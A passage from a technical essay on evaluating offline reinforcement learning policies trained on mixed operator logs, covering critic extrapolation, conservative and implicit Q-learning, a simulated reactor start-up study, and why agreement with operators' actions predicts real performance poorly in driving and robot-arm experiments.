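The method is close to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no shift, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the allowed shift grow large. In the robot experiments, it matched or beat the policy that had collected the data on every task, including one where 30% of the actions in an expert's log were random and the rest had noise added. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted the method to discrete actions, and this version outperformed the other offline algorithms on several Atari games.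 Each of those logs came from a single policy, which is an easier case than a pooled operator log.

The method does not check the generative model. If $G$ wrongly gives the shut valve a probability of 0.1%, a sample of ten candidates will include it in 1% of decisions, and a sample of a thousand will include it in 63%. The faulty critic will select it whenever it is included. A model fitted to two operators, one who opens the valve to 50% and one who opens it to 80%, may also propose 65%, which neither operator used. The restriction also does not exclude mislabelled records, such as the blocked shut-off request described earlier.

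Lin and colleagues take the same idea further. They train a cloned policy without any influence from the critic, freeze it, and use the critic only to choose among the actions the policy proposes. With critics trained by implicit Q-learning, described below, average success on 30 simulated tasks rose from 47.89% to 68.49%. They too warn that considering more candidates increases exposure to ranking errors and weakly supported actions.

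### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning leaves the policy free and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the training objective that pushes down the values of the policy's actions and pushes up those of the logged actions:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

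*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. In an example where the critic stores a separate number for each valve opening, the policy always chooses 50%, and $\alpha = 1$, the method's penalty lowers the estimate for 50% from 10 to 8.5 but raises the estimate for 60% from 9 to 10.

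How well the penalty works also depends on the form of the critic. Suppose the critic is the straight line from before and the policy shuts the valve. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the fitted line becomes less steep, but the shut valve still has the highest value, 12. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the line is flat, and every opening has a value of 9. No choice of $\alpha$ makes 50% the best opening, because the highest point of a sloping line is always at one end. A more flexible critic could lower the value of the shut valve alone, though the objective doesn't ensure that it lowers the value of every dangerous action enough.

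Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised $\alpha$ in a simulated robot task. The share of actions outside the cloned region was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, while success peaked at $\alpha = 10$. Above $\alpha = 10$, success fell and the share outside did not improve. They suggest that a very strong penalty pushes all the values so close together that the critic can no longer rank the actions, as happened with the flat line.

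Mixed logs make the penalty setting harder to choose. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data on two simulated walking tasks, and conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. The penalty favours actions that are common in the log, and those actions may be poor.

### Learning only from actions in the log

Implicit Q-learning avoids asking the critic about unlogged actions during training. It fits a second function, $V(s)$, to the upper part of the range of logged action values in each state:

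$$\min_V \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so values above $V(s)$ get weight $\tau$ and values below it get $1-\tau$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) calls the solution an expectile. In the hot state, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the mean, 9, while $\tau = 0.9$ gives 9.76 and $\tau = 0.99$ gives 9.98. If $Q$ is accurate on the logged actions, $V$ can't exceed the best logged value of 10, however close $\tau$ comes to 1.

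The critic then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is about 8.8 for the warm state when $\tau = 0.9$. To obtain a policy, the algorithm imitates the logged actions with weights proportional to $e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where a larger $\eta$ shifts more weight to high-value actions. With $\eta = 1$, the hot-state policy chooses the 50% action with probability 0.72, the 60% action with probability 0.26 and the 80% action with probability 0.02.

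This keeps unlogged actions out of the critic's training, but the final policy can still choose them. If the policy outputs a single number, weighted imitation averages the logged actions. Here the average is an opening of about 53%, which is harmless, but if one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average goes straight into it. The policy's output in unfamiliar states is also pure extrapolation.

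Some implementations replace the last step. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that one can instead train the policy to maximise the critic while penalising its distance from the data, which means training involves unlogged actions again. Choi and colleagues compared the options on two expert datasets at one setting. Weighted imitation kept its high return, while direct maximisation of the same type of critic failed. Their settings don't make the comparison exactly equal, but an evaluator who hears that a policy "uses implicit Q-learning" should ask how the developers obtained the policy from the critic and what value of $\tau$ they used. When *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied the details of the algorithm, a high $\tau$ cut total performance by 16.2%.

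### Improving once and then stopping

A further option is to estimate the value of the operators' existing practice, improve on it once, and stop. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that this one-step approach beat earlier published results of repeated improvement on a large portion of the D4RL benchmark. They argue that repeated improvement does worse because each round optimises against noisy estimates of a new policy's value and so magnifies their errors. With $Q^\beta$ for the value of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy, the objective is

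$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat{Q}^{\beta}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{with } \pi \text{ kept close to } \beta$$

Fitting $\hat{Q}^\beta$ directly to logged returns avoids spreading errors through bootstrapping. But the estimate accounts for only one new action, while the deployed policy takes one at every step. Maximising over actions even once can still select an unlogged action, and the reactor start-ups show how bad the result can be.

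### The reactor start-ups in detail

HOFLON, the method of Durkin and colleagues, is a one-step method, and so is the successor that Chan and colleagues built. Their log is the set of 100 simulated start-ups described earlier, in which no human made a decision. Both methods fit a critic to the logged discounted returns and search for the best action afresh every half hour. HOFLON chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \; \hat{Q}(s_k,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s_k,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{k-1}\rVert^2$$

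The last term discourages abrupt moves. $\phi$ comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs state-action pairs. Because the network is trained only on logged pairs, a large reconstruction error suggests that a pair is unlike those in the logs.

Durkin and colleagues report an average return of 13,044 for HOFLON, against 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the logged practice. They fitted the expectile to the logged returns rather than to $Q$, which weakens the comparison with implicit Q-learning. Luck can raise an upper expectile of returns just as good actions can, so the result may be poor evidence of how the standard algorithm performs.

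Chan and colleagues tested what the autoencoder contributes by removing it. They also replaced both the critic and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives each prediction a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Their controller chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \; \mu(s_k,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s_k,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{k-1}\rVert^2$$

The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how its predictions vary between data points. Two were tried, the Matérn and the squared-exponential. A run counted as failed if its total reward was below 6,000, and 4 of the 100 logged start-ups also scored below that.

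| Critic | Penalty for unfamiliar actions | Failed runs | Median return | Off-support steps, first 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | 45% |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder, original weight | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 35% |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder, weight × 10,000 | 0 of 15 | 13,372 | 22% |
| Gaussian process, Matérn | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | 80% |
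| Gaussian process, Matérn | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 7.5% |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 15 of 15 | 4,267 | 80% |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | Autoencoder, original weight | 15 of 15 | −3,351 | 80% |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,378 | 48% |

The Matérn critic had a held-out $R^2$ of 0.978, but without a penalty its controller typically set the coolant to 400 K after about 10 hours, which destroyed the run. Far from its training data, a Gaussian process predicts a default value, here the average return in that data. The critic's prediction at 400 K was this default, so it was based on no information about that action.

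At its original weight, the autoencoder penalty could only break near-ties between actions, which is probably not what its designers intended. In an example state, the penalty varied by at most 0.024 return units across the possible actions, while the critic's predictions varied by 247. Decision trees produce many ties because their predictions are constant over blocks of actions, and within a block the penalty favoured the more familiar action.

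The same penalty made the outcome worse with the squared-exponential critic. All 15 runs ended in thermal runaway, whereas without the penalty they had settled in the wrong state. Once the reactor had drifted into unfamiliar states, this critic gave every action the same value, so the autoencoder in effect determined the action. A penalty that works with one critic therefore needs to be retested with each new one.

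With $\kappa = 3$, neither type of Gaussian process failed in 15 runs, but that is a small sample. The runs used five trained critics, each with the same three noise sequences, and failures clustered by critic. Three of the four failures with decision trees came from a single critic. If all 15 runs were independent, zero failures would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 18%. If only the five critics count as independent, the limit is 45%.

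The penalty also offers less protection than three standard deviations would suggest. For one fixed action and a well-calibrated model, the true expected return exceeds $\mu - 3\sigma$ with probability 99.87%. But the controller compares several hundred actions and picks the one that looks best. If 300 of them had independent errors, the chance that at least one true return fell below its lower limit would be about a third. Neighbouring actions have similar errors, so the actual chance is smaller, but Chan and colleagues make clear that the 99.87% does not hold for the whole search or the whole run.

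They also derive a bound on how much worse the controller could be than the historical practice, which they call a heuristic justification and not a guarantee. Ignoring the penalty on moves, the bound is the average of $2\kappa\sigma$ at the historical actions, divided by $1-\gamma$. If $\sigma$ were 4.3 everywhere (its median on the held-out runs), the bound would be 258. A reactor held exactly on target has a discounted return of 500, so even under favourable assumptions the bound allows a loss of about half that.

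The penalty does not ensure that $\sigma$ grows fast enough away from the data. In the valve example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 at an opening of 50%, which gives a penalised value of 9.1 with $\kappa = 3$. The shut valve scores lower only if its $\sigma$ is above about 2. In the reactor, the Matérn critics had no failures at any tested $\kappa$ from 0.5 upwards. With the squared-exponential kernel, 12 of 15 runs failed at $\kappa = 0.25$, and at settings from 0.5 to 2 the controller typically stayed outside the data permanently. Even at $\kappa = 3$, it held the reactor 2 K above its target temperature. For both kernels, 94% of held-out returns fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, so calibration on the log did not show that they needed different settings.

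### Diagnostics for the value function

A simple check is to compare the predicted value of the policy's chosen action with the predicted values of the actions operators took in similar states. In the hot state, the predicted value is 15 for the policy's choice and 10 for the operators'. In the reactor, with the squared-exponential critic at $\kappa = 0.5$, the highest predicted mean was 200 to 400 units above the predictions for the logged actions. The action with that mean had a $\sigma$ of about 200, compared with less than 30 for the logged actions. Some gap is normal, since a better policy should have a higher value. A large gap that coincides with high uncertainty or missing records needs an explanation before anyone trusts the policy.

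The evaluator can also check predictions against the highest possible value. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, no true value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, any prediction above 10 is wrong. Plots of the average prediction during training also help, since the algorithms that performed best in the Atari comparison also had stable value estimates. A stable estimate may still be wrong, though, and critics fitted directly to returns, like those in the reactor study, have no bootstrapping to make them diverge. With a conservative critic, the gap may be small only because training pushed it down, so the comparison needs a separate critic trained without the penalty.

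Disagreement between critics can reveal value estimates that the data doesn't support, provided the critics can extrapolate differently. Straight lines fitted to the three valve returns would all predict 15 for the shut valve, but the curve's prediction differs from that by 115. It is therefore better to vary the type of model as well as the random seed. It is also better to measure disagreement at the policy's actions, because critics trained on the same log will usually agree on the logged ones. Fitted Q-evaluation trains another value function, which can extrapolate in the same way, so its agreement with the critic adds little reassurance.

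Distance to the nearest logged action does not depend on the critic. The evaluator should find logged states close to the current one and measure how far the policy's action is from the actions taken there. A single distance over all state and action variables can hide an unusual action. For example, if the state has 20 measurements that all look normal, a shut valve changes only one coordinate in 21. Lin and colleagues found that 6.8% of the cloned policy's actions fell outside the region even though it was trained only to imitate, which makes their result a useful baseline.

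If the deployed policy differs from the policy that supplied the training targets, it is worth measuring how far each one's actions are from the recorded actions. Choi and colleagues trained chains of four policies in which only the first supplied targets. The first policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than the corresponding TD3+BC policy, while the last, which they deployed, moved farther away.

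A large distance means that evidence about an action is missing, but the action may still be safe. With the Matérn critics, the median share of off-support steps in the first 20 hours was 42% at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 7.5% at $\kappa = 3$, yet no run failed at either setting and the returns were nearly equal. A safety filter can use the same distance at run time, but it will block some good actions along with the bad ones.

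Held-out error can reveal a critic that misjudges logged actions, but not one that misjudges only actions missing from the logs, as in the reactor start-ups. Low held-out error therefore does not belong among these diagnostics. The straight line has zero error on every logged hot-state record. Its target of 13.5 for the warm state also satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so checking the critic's consistency from one step to the next also misses the problem.

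A good overall fit may not even show that the critic can rank familiar actions. Suppose expected returns vary between states with a standard deviation of 100, and between the actions within a state with a standard deviation of 5. A critic that ignored the action would still explain 99.75% of the variation. In the reactor study, the five decision-tree critics had validation scores between 0.9926 and 0.9927, but without the autoencoder, one failed under all three noise sequences and three never failed.

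## Measuring agreement with the operators

An evaluator who distrusts the critic can skip value estimates and measure how often the learned policy chooses the same action as the operators on held-out runs. This check needs no rewards or simulator, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### Four scores and a hot valve

Suppose the policy outputs one action $\pi(s_i)$ for each of $N$ logged states, and the operator took action $a_i$. Three common scores are

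$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\pi(s_i)-a_i|\le\delta\,\big], \quad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\pi(s_i)-a_i|, \quad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(\pi(s_i)-a_i\big)^2$$

The first score counts exact matches when $\delta = 0$ and matches within a tolerance when $\delta$ is larger. The others are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error. If the policy outputs probabilities, the evaluator can also average $\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the log-likelihood of the logged actions, which rises as the policy gives those actions more probability.

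For the 100 hot-state records in the valve example, the first three scores look like this, with errors in percentage points of valve opening:

| Policy in the hot state | Exact match | Match within 10 points | MAE | MSE | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 40% | 80% | 10 | 220 | 10 |
| Always 60% | 40% | 80% | 8 | 120 | 9 |
| Always 80% | 20% | 20% | 20 | 520 | 7 |
| Always shut | 0% | 0% | 60 | 3,720 | −100 |

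The shut valve ranks last on every score, so any of them would be enough to reveal this fault in a report on the hot state alone. The scores are less useful for finding the best policy. The match rates don't distinguish 50% from 60%, and both errors are lower at 60% only because 60% is in the middle of what the operators did.

### The ceiling in a mixed log

In a single state, a policy's expected rate of exact matches is

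$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

Suppose operator A made 70% of the decisions in some state and always took one action, while operator B made the other 30% and always took another. A policy that isn't given the operator's identity can match at most 70% of these decisions, by always taking A's action. If it copies the two operators' frequencies, it matches 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If it always takes B's action, it matches 30%, even if B is the better operator. A score of 65% is therefore close to the maximum here, but an evaluator who doesn't know the maximum may mistake it for a weak result.

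In the hot state, the ceiling on agreement is 40%. For a whole log, the ceiling is the average over states of the largest $\beta(a \mid s)$, which the evaluator can estimate from the behaviour model.

The log-likelihood also has a maximum, but it is reached by a different policy, one that copies the operators' action frequencies. In the 70/30 state, this policy scores −0.61 per decision. A policy that takes A's action 95% of the time scores only −0.93, although it matches 68% of the decisions, compared with 58% for the policy that copies the frequencies. Teams using different scores can therefore rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

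A policy can exceed the ceiling on agreement if its inputs reveal which operator was in control. The previous few valve positions may be enough, because the policy can then continue whatever the operator was already doing. Once the policy runs on its own, those positions result from its own actions, and the advantage may disappear. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, gave a simple driving planner two seconds of the car's past motion. Its score for agreement with human drivers rose from 69 to 72 out of 100, but its score for driving in simulation fell from 51 to 38.

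Memory doesn't always hurt a cloned policy. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from six people of differing skill for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study often called robomimic. On a task where a simulated arm fits a square nut over a rod, a cloned policy with memory succeeded in 78.0% of trials, compared with 52.7% for one without. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check the policy's inputs, but only a closed-loop test shows whether the memory helps.

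The squared error also favours policies that average the drivers' actions, even when the average leads straight into an obstacle that the drivers passed on either side. If half of them pass one metre to the left and half one metre to the right, a policy that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half the records and 4 on the rest, which averages 2. Driving straight ahead, which no driver did, averages 1, the lowest possible. The absolute error doesn't distinguish between these policies, because it averages 1 for both swerves and every path between them. If 70% of the drivers go left, the absolute error is lowest for the full left swerve, but the squared error is lowest only 0.4 metres to the left.

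Mandlekar and colleagues saw what seems to be the same effect in their mixed human data. Their standard policy could represent several distinct actions in one state. When they replaced it with one that outputs a single action, success fell. The largest relative drop was 58%, on a task where one arm passes a hammer to another.

### Rare decisions vanish in the average

The hot state makes up only 1% of the valve log, so a fault there hardly affects the overall score. Let a match now mean an opening within 15 points of the operator's. An opening of 65% then matches all 100 hot records, and a shut valve matches none. Compare two policies:

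- The first matches 96% of the 9,900 ordinary decisions and shuts the valve whenever the reactor is hot. It scores 9,504 out of 10,000, or 95.04%.
- The second matches 90% of the ordinary decisions and opens the hot valve to 65%. It scores 9,010 out of 10,000, or 90.1%.

The dangerous policy's agreement score is almost five points higher. The order would reverse if hot decisions made up more than about 5.7% of the log. It also reverses if the two regions are weighted equally, which gives the dangerous policy 48% and the other policy 95%.

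Real driving data show the same pattern. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested three existing models on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos. Each model had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The weakest model was right 78.0% of the time overall but only 32.4% of the time in turns. The strongest was right 83.3% of the time overall and 50.7% in turns. The two models therefore differed by about 5 points overall but by about 18 points in turns, where steering matters most.

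Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, apply this idea within a single run. When a robot gripper moves a bottle, the grasp decides whether the task succeeds. The path afterwards can vary freely, but it takes up most of the recording and produces most of the error. The team had a vision-language model mark the critical intervals in each held-out demonstration, such as grasping and inserting, and computed the error only there. They also smoothed the predicted actions the way the robot's software would, and allowed for small differences in timing.

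The new score was tested on 27 policies in simulation. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The plain squared error reached −0.61 and the new score −0.87. Restricting the plain error to critical intervals, with no other change, gave −0.78. Among five policies trained on different amounts of data, the plain error had a correlation of +0.90, so it ranked them almost backwards. Selecting by the new score would have given the best of the 27 policies, while selecting by the lowest plain error would have given one with a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

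Results on a real arm were less consistent. The correlations for the new score ran from −0.40 to −1.00 in two tasks where the same people collected the training and held-out data, and from −1.00 to +0.40 in two tasks where different people collected the held-out data. Each correlation covers only four policies, and the tasks differed as well as the people, so this is weak evidence about the effect of operators. Still, Huang and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that a policy can do the task well but score poorly because it doesn't move the way the held-out operator does. A mixed log will often have this mismatch.

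### A better policy can score worse

An agreement score counts any action that differs from the operator's as an error, even when it is better. In the hot state, the best policy the log supports is to always open the valve to 50%, which differs from the operators' action in 60% of the records.

Copying a failure also raises a policy's agreement score as much as copying a success. In a small dataset built by Mandlekar and colleagues, one operator recorded two demonstrations for each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in the right bin and one that tossed it outside. Where the two demonstrations differ, a policy that always succeeds can match only about half the records, the same share as a policy that always tosses the can away.

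Driving offers the best-documented conflict between agreement and performance. Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and scored planners from 0 to 100 in two ways. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path over the next eight seconds follows the human driver's, while the simulator replays the recording. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds, and the simulator counts collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Here are the scores on 1,118 scenes, with other cars that react to the planner:

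| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned long-range path) | 84 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.77. In one scene, the rule-based planner gets a low open-loop score because it picks a different lane from the human, though it stays safely on the road. PDM-Open picks the human's lane, but its small errors build up once it is driving, and it leaves the road.

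A planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's path and corrects only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller never uses. This raises the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the car makes exactly the same manoeuvres.

Even the human's own path scores only 80 in the closed-loop test. Part of the shortfall comes from the controller, which sometimes drifts off the path it receives, and part presumably comes from other cars no longer behaving as they did in the recording. The closed-loop score is also an imperfect standard. PDM-Closed chooses between candidate paths with a formula that closely resembles that score, so its 92 slightly overstates how well it drives. All the tests also used a single simulator, whose reactive cars Dauner and colleagues call unrealistically passive.

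### States the operators never reached

An agreement score covers only the states in the test log, and a policy's small errors can lead it to states outside that log. To measure how much this matters, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in a simulator, varying the data, the network and the training method. They then compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with its success on 25 trips through an unfamiliar town.

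On ordinary recordings, which came from an automated expert that rarely strayed from its lane, the absolute correlation between squared error and success rate was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers used recordings with random steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they added cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side to include views a car might have after going off course. They computed these figures after discarding the worse half of the models. This usually lowers a correlation, but it is also more realistic, since an evaluator rarely has to choose between a good model and a very bad one.

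This suggests that the least tidy runs in an operator log may be the most useful for testing. When a novice lets the temperature drift and then recovers it, the log records states that an expert never enters. An evaluator who removes such runs from the test data would lose the records of those states.

Two of the driving models had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error lasting a second or two can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

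Other scores helped somewhat. On the ordinary recordings, absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 with success. Classifying steering as left, straight or right and counting the misclassifications gave 0.65. Counting errors larger than a set fraction of the expert's steering angle gave 0.64. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over several steps did not improve the correlation further.

Those gains don't carry over reliably to newer systems. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared the same kinds of scores with a broader measure of driving quality on a harder benchmark. The left-straight-right score had a correlation of 0.22 with that measure, and the relative-error score had a correlation of 0.56. The study's new metric reached 0.69, 0.08 higher than any earlier one, but this still leaves about half of the variation in driving quality unexplained.

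### Choosing a policy by its score

Developers often use agreement to choose between versions of a policy. Codevilla and colleagues tried this for six design decisions in two towns. The model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 cases, while choosing by the relative-error score found the best driver in 10. Picking at random would have found it in about four, since each decision had only two to four options.

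Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether the lowest loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on held-out demonstrations identifies the best version of a robot-arm policy. They saved each policy at regular intervals during training and ran every saved version in simulation. The version with the lowest loss performed between 10% and 100% worse than the best version, as did the last version saved.

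Part of that gap may be luck. For some policies, the researchers ran 40 versions with 50 trials each and used the highest success rate as the standard. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the best of the 40 would still score about 65% by chance, and a typical version would look almost a quarter worse. Luck could explain the smaller drops, but not a policy whose success rate falls to zero.

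### A robot arm that never moved

Cowling (2026) ran a similar comparison on a real robot in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* A cheap six-joint arm had to pick up a green ball, rather than either of two red ones, and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a block of future actions directly, and Diffusion Policy produces one by gradually removing noise from random numbers. SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models that other developers had already trained on data from many robots.

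The study scored 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts, or attempts on the arm. Each rollout began from a rest position, with the balls in one of ten fixed layouts, and lasted at most 30 seconds. The agreement score was the mean absolute error over the six joints and all the steps the robot would carry out before planning again.

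Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success. But more demonstrations both reduce error and raise success, so the two would be correlated even if the error carried no other information. Cowling simulated the correlation that the number of demonstrations would produce by itself. Diffusion Policy appears twice below because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations without the idle pause at the start.

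| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies with equal data | Rollouts that never started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

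The second and third columns are nearly the same, and none of the correlations in the fourth differs reliably from zero. The error therefore added no information about a policy's chances of success beyond the number of demonstrations it had seen.

Across kinds of policy, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Among the five rows of the table, at 200 demonstrations each, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. With only five rows, a correlation that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 12, so the Diffusion Policy's 3 successes in 110 rollouts are the firmer result.

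In most of these failures, the arm stayed in its rest position until time ran out. No held-out demonstration contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The untrimmed recordings also begin with a pause, during which the correct action is to hold still, so a policy that never moves matches those frames perfectly.

Trimming the pauses from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), also credits the trimming with removing the failure. But the held-out error got slightly worse, although the comparison is inexact because the trimmed and untrimmed test sets contain different frames. Scoring only critical intervals would probably not have exposed the problem either, since those intervals also come from demonstrations in which the arm moved. A log of reactor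 start-ups has the same gap, because it contains only runs that started.

Four SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their 10 rollouts, although their errors differed by only about 1%. Lighting also affected how often a policy started. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 rollouts in the test room, which was dimmer than the room in the recordings, and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. Error on the held-out demonstrations could not reflect this weakness because they had the same lighting as the training data.

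The result also depends on which error the developers report. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and their loss measures the error in the repair. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of their final actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping training when the held-out loss was lowest would have ended every run at the first saved version. Policies trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest loss on their training demonstrations, which they fitted almost perfectly, but they succeeded least often.

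The study is limited to one task on one arm in one laboratory, and its only author works at a company, fysical.ai. Most policies had ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. Cowling also scored the policies over different numbers of future steps (24 for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT). Errors grow with the distance into the future, which alone may explain why ACT had the highest error. Cowling also suggests that ACT avoids a penalty because it predicts an average motion, but that would make its error lower.

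The evidence is also limited for mixed operator logs because the demonstrations seem to come from one person, and all the policies were trained to imitate that person. A policy trained to outperform its operators will depart from their actions by design, so I expect its agreement score to predict its success even less well.

### What agreement is good for

Measuring agreement is still useful because it finds gross faults in minutes. For example, the reactor log gives two conflicting temperature ranges, so a developer could easily read its coolant actions on the wrong scale. The policy's actions would then differ from the operators' by a systematic amount, which a plot of the errors would show. Cowling recommends held-out action error for finding broken training runs and for deciding when to stop training. ACT, for example, came within 2% of its final error after 20% to 40% of its training,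 which is useful to know when training is expensive.

High agreement also keeps a policy within the range where the log provides evidence about its value. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, build this agreement into the policy. They fit a decision tree to predict clinicians' treatments, then allow only the most common treatments in each patient group the tree forms. The number of treatments allowed limits how far the policy can depart from practice, and they argue that keeping it small makes off-policy evaluation reliable. Their estimates from rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis records suggest that such policies could outperform current care. For the valve, this restriction would rule out the shut position, but it wouldn't protect against a bad habit that is common among operators.

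The best evidence that agreement predicts success comes from Cowling's rollouts in which the arm started. For SmolVLA, held-out error had a correlation of −0.81 with success in those rollouts, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. SmolVLA and π0.5, the only pair with equal horizons, had almost equal errors after 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11) and almost equal success rates once the arm had started (71% and 73%). Over all rollouts, however, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

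The −0.81 warrants some caution because Cowling doesn't compare it with what the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Everywhere else, the error was no longer useful after that comparison. The match between SmolVLA and π0.5 avoids this problem, but it is only one pair.

### Reporting agreement

A single overall percentage conceals nearly everything an evaluator needs. A better report breaks the score down by operator and by region of the state space, and compares it with how well the operators agree with each other. For operators $i$ and $j$ in the same state, the expected rate of exact matches is $\sum_a \beta_i(a \mid s)\,\beta_j(a \mid s)$. In the hot state this gives:

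| | Match with A (20 records) | Match with B (80 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 100% | 0% |
| Operator B | 0% | 50% |
| Policy: always 50% open | 0% | 50% |
| Policy: always shut | 0% | 0% |

The policy that opens the valve to 50% matches B's decisions exactly as often as B's decisions match each other. Without that comparison, its overall match of 40% would look poor. The policy that shuts the valve never matches either operator's decisions, because both operators always kept the coolant flowing in this region.

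The evaluator should also report how severe the disagreements are, which the distance between the two actions measures poorly. Valve openings of 50% and 80% are 30 points apart, and both keep the reactor safe. Openings of 5% and 0% are only 5 points apart, but at 0% no coolant flows. Plant staff can define the severe cases before anyone sees the results, for example as "less cooling than any operator used above the alarm temperature". The evaluator then counts these cases separately and sends them to experts for review. Plots of outcome against the size of the disagreement, which studies of sepsis dosing have used, can't replace this process because the sickest patients may be the ones whose doses deviate most.

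An evaluation should report the share of runs that contain a severe disagreement. If a policy has no severe disagreements in 100 hot-state decisions, and those decisions are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3%. If the 100 decisions came from only ten start-ups, the upper bound on the share of start-ups with a severe disagreement is 26%.

Agreement is worth reporting separately for the moments when an operator acted after a quiet period. Cowling proposes a test, not yet tried, that shows each policy the opening frames of a demonstration, while the robot arm is still at rest, and checks whether the policy's predicted actions would move the arm within a second. On a plant, the evaluator could take the last steady minutes before each logged intervention and check whether the policy would also have intervened, and how much later.

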